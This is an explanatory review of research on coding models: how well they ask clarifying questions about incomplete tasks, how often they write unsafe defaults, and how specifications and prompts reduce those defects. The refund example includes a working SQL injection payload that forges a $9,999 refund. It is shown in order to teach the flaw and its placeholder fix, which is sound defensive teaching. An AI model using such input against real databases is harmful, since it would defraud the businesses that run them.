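Users often don't know which details a model needs, but the model could ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 reports of software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. GPT-4o shortened each report and removed much of the detail, such as code and error messages. Six models then tried to fix the software with the full report, with the short one, and with the short one plus a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user, answered from the full report, and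 also knew which files needed changes.

When the prompt required the models to ask questions, the share of problems they solved rose by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

The number of questions a model asked did not reliably indicate how useful they were. Llama asked 2.6 on average, many of them too general to produce useful answers. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked 6.0. Sonnet usually read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately, sometimes for details that were in the code, and then often looked them up anyway.

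The researchers also tested whether models ask questions when asking is optional. They gave each model either a full or a short report and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. A neutral prompt said the model could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one called questions critical to success.

| | Didn't ask about a short report (neutral) | Asked about a full report (neutral) | Didn't ask about a short report (strong) | Asked about a full report (strong) |
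|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects with the strong prompt. Llama asked about almost everything, including reports that were already complete, and DeepSeek asked less when the prompt more strongly encouraged questions. An instruction to ask therefore needs testing with each model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions only in the first three turns, so a model that asked later appears in the table as not having asked.

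Newer models still missed most gaps in Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). Its 300 tasks are split evenly between software changes and database queries, and each has three to five gaps or contradictions. A simulated person answers a model's question only if it concerns one of those gaps or contradictions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

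| | Software tasks solved, full information | Solved when the model had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The fall in solved tasks is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solve without asking, and because a model has to close every gap to pass. The last column better measures how well the models noticed what was missing. Gemini and Opus noticed more of the gaps on database queries than on software tasks, and the two GPT models noticed fewer. Opus did best, asking questions about 61% of the gaps and solving 39% of the tasks.

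Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. Opus asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. For example, one query asks for "quick pit stops" without a time limit, and a model may not realize that it needs one until it finds that the database has no category for quick stops.

The models in *ClarifyCodeBench* asked too little about the gaps, even though these were in the problem text. Each problem needed an average of about 1.6 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3, and slightly fewer with its reasoning mode on. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of its questions missed the gap. When a problem had two gaps, the best model asked about both in only 8% of cases. Of the five models tested without reasoning, three noticed two thirds of the missing units, though that figure probably rests on very few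 examples. None of the five noticed more than an eighth of the missing rules for comparing items. If a model interprets a problem the same way in every sample (semantic collapse), its samples don't conflict, so nothing in them suggests a question.

Most of the eleven agents tested in *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark of ambiguous instructions, also lacked a systematic way to clarify a request.

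### Asking before a larger project

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but then had to build the software without further help. It had instructions to clarify critical details, such as how to start the program and what its inputs and outputs should be. An agent passed a task only if its software passed every acceptance test.

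The researchers compared three conditions for two of the nine models.

| Tasks passed | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions thus recovered at least half of the score lost to missing requirements. Scores without contact with the client were very low partly because the tests expect the program to start in a particular way and produce particular output. A model that can't ask has to guess both, so it may fail the tests with software that would otherwise suit the client. Still, agents that could ask questions scored well below those given complete requirements, although they knew they should ask. Stronger models scored higher after asking, up to 67% for GPT-6 Astra, but the researchers didn't test them with complete requirements.

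Agents sometimes misunderstood a requirement even after the client had explained it. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Of the requirements that were missing at first but that the client then fully explained, the agents got 2.8 to 6.4% wrong. The software passed the tests for 86 to 91% of the requirements an agent had described correctly, compared with 34 to 68% of those it had described wrongly. Having agents state the requirements back to the client before they start could help the client catch some of these misunderstandings, but it wouldn't catch the 6 to 8% of all requirements that the agents described correctly and then failed to build.

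## Unsafe defaults in generated code and the effect of stating safety requirements

A program can pass all of a client's acceptance tests and still be unsafe, because such tests mostly use ordinary input, which unsafe defaults handle correctly. These defaults fail when an amount falls exactly between two cents, someone submits text designed to cause damage, or a network fault makes a website send the same request twice. If the prompt doesn't cover these cases, the model determines how the code will handle them.

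### Two versions of a refund

Suppose a shop's programmer asks for a Python function that refunds a percentage of an order's price and records the refund in a database. A model might write this:

```python
def refund(db, order_id, price, percent):
    amount = round(price * percent / 100, 2)
    db.execute(f"INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) "
               f"VALUES ('{order_id}', {amount})")
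    return amount
```

The function records the correct amount for half of a $10.00 order but is a cent short for half of a $5.35 order. The exact result is $2.675, which the shop rounds up to $2.68. Python stores these amounts as floating-point numbers, which can only approximate most decimal fractions. Its nearest approximation to 2.675 is slightly lower, so the function returns 2.67.

The function also builds its SQL database command by joining pieces of text, which can allow an attack called SQL injection. If a customer can submit `7', 9999) --` as an order id, the database records a refund of $9,999 and ignores the amount the function calculated, because two hyphens in SQL turn the rest of the line into a comment.

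The function also doesn't protect against repeated requests. If the website loses its connection before the reply arrives, it may send the request again, and the customer gets two refunds. A payment function with the same gap charges the customer twice.

A safer version looks like this:

```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP

def refund(db, order_id, price, percent, request_key):
    amount = Decimal(price) * Decimal(percent) / 100
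    amount = amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)
    db.execute("INSERT INTO refunds (request_key, order_id, amount) "
               "VALUES (?, ?, ?) ON CONFLICT (request_key) DO NOTHING",
               (request_key, order_id, str(amount)))
    return amount
```

`Decimal` calculates exactly here, as long as the price arrives as text or as a `Decimal`. The question marks are placeholders for values that the database receives separately from the command, so it never treats those values as SQL. The website chooses a `request_key` for each refund and sends the same key with every retry. If the table allows each key only once, a retry adds nothing. Programmers call such an operation idempotent because repeating it has no further effect.

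The key requires a new parameter and a new database column. A model can switch to `Decimal` on its own, but it can't protect against retries unless the rest of the shop's software supports the key.

Models may write the first version because it is shorter and resembles a lot of existing code. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing small web servers and found that correct, secure programs were 5.9% longer on average than correct but exploitable ones. The difference was 15.1% for a calculator, where the easy solution is to run whatever the user types as program code. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) suggests that models omit certain memory checks in C because most C code on the internet omits them.

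### How often models write unsafe code

Veracode, which sells code-security tools, tested AI-generated code for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and found no known vulnerability in an average of 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in its first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Models avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tasks but avoided cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a stranger has submitted, in only 15%.

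Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested newer models on larger tasks. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code at three scales (a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project), and had six coding agents write it again from a description of what it should do. This made 450 tasks. In one task, the agent had to write a service that attaches disks by running a system command. The description specified the command's effect but not how to start it safely.

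Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, depending on the model, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and withstood the attack. These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases in which earlier code had contained a vulnerability. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and was also tested, ranking in the middle of the group.

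### A pre-registered test of a 267-word specification

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a short, fixed text could change these choices. Dhuri pre-registered the study by recording the hypotheses and the method of analysis before collecting any results, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. Dhuri amended the plan four times, always before the models wrote any programs.

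The study has 50 Python tasks of the kind found in finance, healthcare and insurance. Twelve involve money, 12 involve requests that someone might send twice, 12 involve dates and times, and 14 involve logins and access. One task, for example, is to write code for a partial refund, with no mention of `Decimal` or rounding. Another is to write a job that runs at 2:30 every night in New York, even when the clocks change.

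Five models received each task twice, once alone and once after the same 267-word specification. They had no tools and gave one answer each time, for a total of 500 programs. Dhuri never replaced an answer that a model had successfully returned.

The specification describes the setting as a finance and healthcare codebase and lists rules for any code in it. Code must represent money as `Decimal` or whole cents, attach a time zone to every time value, and pass values to SQL only through placeholders. Any handler that can receive a repeated request must check a key from the caller before it acts. Other rules cover passwords, credentials, file paths and web redirects. The specification doesn't refer to any particular task.

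Dhuri also wrote nine checkers, each of which searches a program's structure for one kind of defect. Only checkers relevant to the task counted, and each could add at most one finding per program.

| Model | Findings, task alone | Findings with specification | Reduction per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 | 0.56 |
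| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 2 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 0.16 |

The reduction was statistically significant for every model. The program written with the specification had fewer findings than its counterpart in 95 of the 250 pairs, the same number in 150, and more in five.

Dhuri observes that the specification helped most where a model's unprompted code was worst. This is partly arithmetic, since GPT-5.6 Sol had only 12 findings in 50 tasks, so its count couldn't fall by more than 0.24 per task. The relative reductions differed less between models, ranging from 67% to 93%.

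With the specification, defects in handling money fell from 66 to 8, and cases of missing protection against repeated requests fell from 32 to 2. Without it, more than half of the programs for tasks that needed this protection lacked it. Defects in logins and access fell less, from 19 to 8. Two date tasks made time zones a central part of the request, and no model made a time-zone error in either, with or without the specification. This suggests that a rule works just as well in the task itself as in the specification, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

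Dhuri then ran Bandit, a widely used Python security scanner, on all 500 programs. It reported 53 issues of medium or high severity in programs written from the task alone and 11 in those written with the specification. Every model had fewer such issues with the specification.

### Were the programs correct?

Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked. A later check found that all 236 complete programs written with the specification compiled, as did 247 of the 248 written without it, but compiling shows little more than that the syntax is correct. A program can avoid an error by leaving out part of its task. For example, a refund function that never calculates an amount has no floating-point error. Wu and colleagues count a program as secure only if it also works, because a program that does nothing would pass every security test.

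Dhuri acknowledges the problem and cites research by Dai and colleagues in which several methods for generating secure code more than halved a model's score on tests that covered both function and security. Some of those methods often removed the vulnerable lines or produced unrelated code. The specification could also break working software more subtly. It includes an instruction to require a key from the caller, so a handler may reject every payment notice from a service that doesn't send one. A functional test would reveal this failure, which none of the nine checkers would detect.

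Dhuri also wrote the specification, the tasks and the checkers, and had already published a book that recommends the specification. Dhuri reviewed a random sample of 18 findings and judged all of them correct. The specification names the defects that the checkers count, which Dhuri defends as the point of the experiment. That is a fair defence of a test of whether models follow these rules, since the checkers examine code and a model gains nothing by repeating a rule in a comment. But the experiment doesn't show that the programs had fewer defects overall. A model that concentrated on the listed rules could have made more mistakes of other kinds, and the checkers would have missed them.

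Bandit provides better evidence on this because Dhuri didn't write its rules. But those rules partly overlap with the specification, and the paper doesn't break the 53 and 11 issues down by type. Sixteen programs were also cut off partway through, 14 of them written with the specification, and most of the nine checkers can't parse an incomplete program. When Dhuri excluded the affected pairs, the checker results held for all five models, but the paper doesn't report the same recalculation for Bandit. Bandit can't parse incomplete programs either, so its count of 11 may be too low.

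The results therefore suggest that current models usually follow these rules in their code when a short text states them, at least for small Python tasks. The results don't show how many of the programs a company could use.

### General reminders and named weaknesses

Dhuri contrasts the specification with general instructions to write secure code and cites Blain and Noiseux, who tested such an instruction on 50 tasks with five models. The share of programs with a vulnerability fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250. The share fell by 12 percentage points for Mistral Large but rose by two points for Llama 3.3 70B.

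This is weak evidence that general instructions fail. The models were old by 2026, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyser did the scoring. The analyser assumes that numbers have 32 bits, so it may flag some memory code that would be safe on a modern 64-bit machine. The instruction was also partly specific, because it told the models to guard against integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. Naming the danger didn't help much, since memory code with this weakness barely improved.

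Effects were larger in other tests. When Vero and colleagues added a general reminder to follow good security practice, the three reasoning models they tested wrote considerably more programs that were both correct and secure, while the other models' results hardly changed. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that prompts about security reduced vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%. The prompts were least reliable when the requested function conflicted with secure practice. A general reminder is therefore worth including, particularly for reasoning models, but its effect is hard to predict.

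Vero and colleagues also gave models a list of the exact vulnerabilities the tests would look for. This produced the most programs that were both correct and secure, but fewer programs worked overall. Dhuri's study could not detect this kind of trade-off. Vero and colleagues call the list unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every weakness.

Models still write many vulnerable programs when the prompt accurately lists the weaknesses to avoid. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave leading models such a list and asked for secure production code. A scanner found a vulnerability in 23% of the programs on average. The rate for ordinary requests is probably lower, because the researchers chose prompts that had already produced vulnerable code.

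They then used these failures to write better instructions. They gave a model the faulty programs, with the scanner's findings and line numbers, and it proposed changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The software tested the new versions, kept the best and repeated the process. The resulting prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48% on new tasks without lowering the share of programs that passed unit tests. The same scanner guided the changes and measured the result, so this study is circular in a similar way to Dhuri's. However, its unit tests make it less likely that the models became safer by leaving out required functionality.

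*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reviews several studies and finds that guidance about particular weaknesses consistently outperforms general instructions. In one of the studies, by Kharma and colleagues, a prompt that combined specific remedies with general and language-specific safety rules reduced vulnerabilities by 94.5%. More specific guidance may tend to work better because it can describe the code to write, as a rule about placeholders does, while the name of a weakness describes only a danger.

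### Instruction files

Many teams keep their rules in an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads before it starts work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. With the developer-written files, the agents solved 2.4% more tasks on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). With model-written files, they solved 2% fewer of these tasks on average and 0.5% fewer of 300 tasks from an older benchmark, but neither change was significant. The model-written files also raised the cost by more than 20%, because the agents explored, tested and reasoned more.

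*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no improvement in three Python projects, but the study was too small to rule out gains below about 10 to 15 percentage points.

In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, the agents followed the instructions well, so the files changed their behaviour. But both studies measured whether an agent solved its task, not whether the code was secure. A file could halve the number of SQL injection vulnerabilities without affecting either study's results. The files also contained mostly project overviews, style guides and test commands, which have little to do with security.

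Dhuri concludes that instruction files don't help unless they contain specifications. That may be true, but none of these studies tested it. Dhuri plans to put the 267-word specification into an AGENTS.md file and repeat the experiment with agents, which would test this directly.

### Long lists of rules

If twelve rules help, a team may be tempted to write fifty. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measured how often 15 models satisfied each of several instructions given together. On average, the results fit a simple formula:

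rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Here k is the number of instructions. The average satisfaction rate was 72% with one instruction, and the formula gives about 44% with seven and 29% with twelve. The steadiest model kept 98% of its rate with each additional instruction, while the least steady kept only 72%.

Dhuri's specification has about a dozen rules, some of which overlap, but only a few apply to any one task. A refund function, for example, has no passwords to store and no redirects to check. The low number of findings therefore doesn't show how models would perform if every rule applied at once.

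Agents have more trouble following rules that depend on each other. In *ANCHOR* (2026), agents satisfied about 54% of linked requirements when there was one link and 40% to 44% when there were four. They often carried out all the required steps but in the wrong order. Order matters in a payment handler because checking the request key after charging the customer doesn't prevent a second charge.

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) seems to show the same decline but mostly measures something else. Agents had to build a web service from the same detailed description each time, with more and more requirements about its internal design. The first version specified only the web framework. The strictest also specified a layered structure, a particular database and a library for accessing it. Among the more capable combinations of model and agent software, the share of passed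 checks fell by 30 percentage points on average.

The agents mostly followed the rules, although Dhuri describes this as declining adherence. When Dente and colleagues ignored rule violations and counted only whether the service worked, the score still fell by 28 points. Requiring a particular database lowered the score by 14 to 19 points and requiring the layered structure lowered it by 9, while requiring the access library made almost no difference. The decline thus depended largely on how much extra work a rule created. Using `Decimal` adds almost no work, but protection against repeated requests needs storage and the right order of steps, so it is more likely to cause new errors.

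### Thinking first

A specification may also help simply because it makes a model reason before writing code. Garg tested this in *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (InfoQ, 2026). On ten kinds of simple function, two strong models scored 59% when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they only reasoned about unusual cases first. On easy tasks, then, reasoning alone accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit.

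Dhuri didn't include a condition like this, or one with 267 words of neutral text. Extra thought alone might lead a model to add idempotency keys, though Dhuri argues it wouldn't. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 of their own vulnerable programs to review, and the models recognized the vulnerability in 78.7% of them. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that criticizes everything would have scored well. Still, the result suggests that models can identify many dangers that they don't account for when writing code. A model asked what could go wrong with a payment handler may well mention retries.

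Reasoning can't replace a specification when the missing information exists only inside the company. A model can infer that retries are dangerous, but not that the shop's website sends its key in `request_key` or that the shop rounds halves up.

How a specification reaches the model may matter too. Garg had a weaker model build a banking service with 20 rules. Asking for a specification and the code in one prompt gave a pass rate of 23.8%, the same as asking for the code alone. Having the model write the specification and then implement it in a separate step gave 45%. But the comparison had only four runs, and the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). The two-step method also gave the model another attempt at the problem.

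### Which statements to write down

The strongest evidence is for short rules that state what the code must do in a situation the task involves. "Write secure code" leaves the model to identify the danger and choose a remedy, which reasoning models do better than others. "Avoid SQL injection" identifies the danger, while "send values only through placeholders" also gives the remedy and lets a checker verify the result.

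Garg's banking specification has a good example of such a rule for money transfers, and a programmer can test each part of it. If the service has already processed a request with the same key, it must return the earlier result without moving any money. Otherwise, it must check that the account has enough money, then debit one account and credit the other as a single operation.

For the refund function, the equivalent rule is that a second call with the same key returns the first refund and records nothing new. The programmer can call the function twice, count the rows in the table and compare the amount with $2.68. This test would detect a double refund, and would also fail a program that avoided one by recording no refund.
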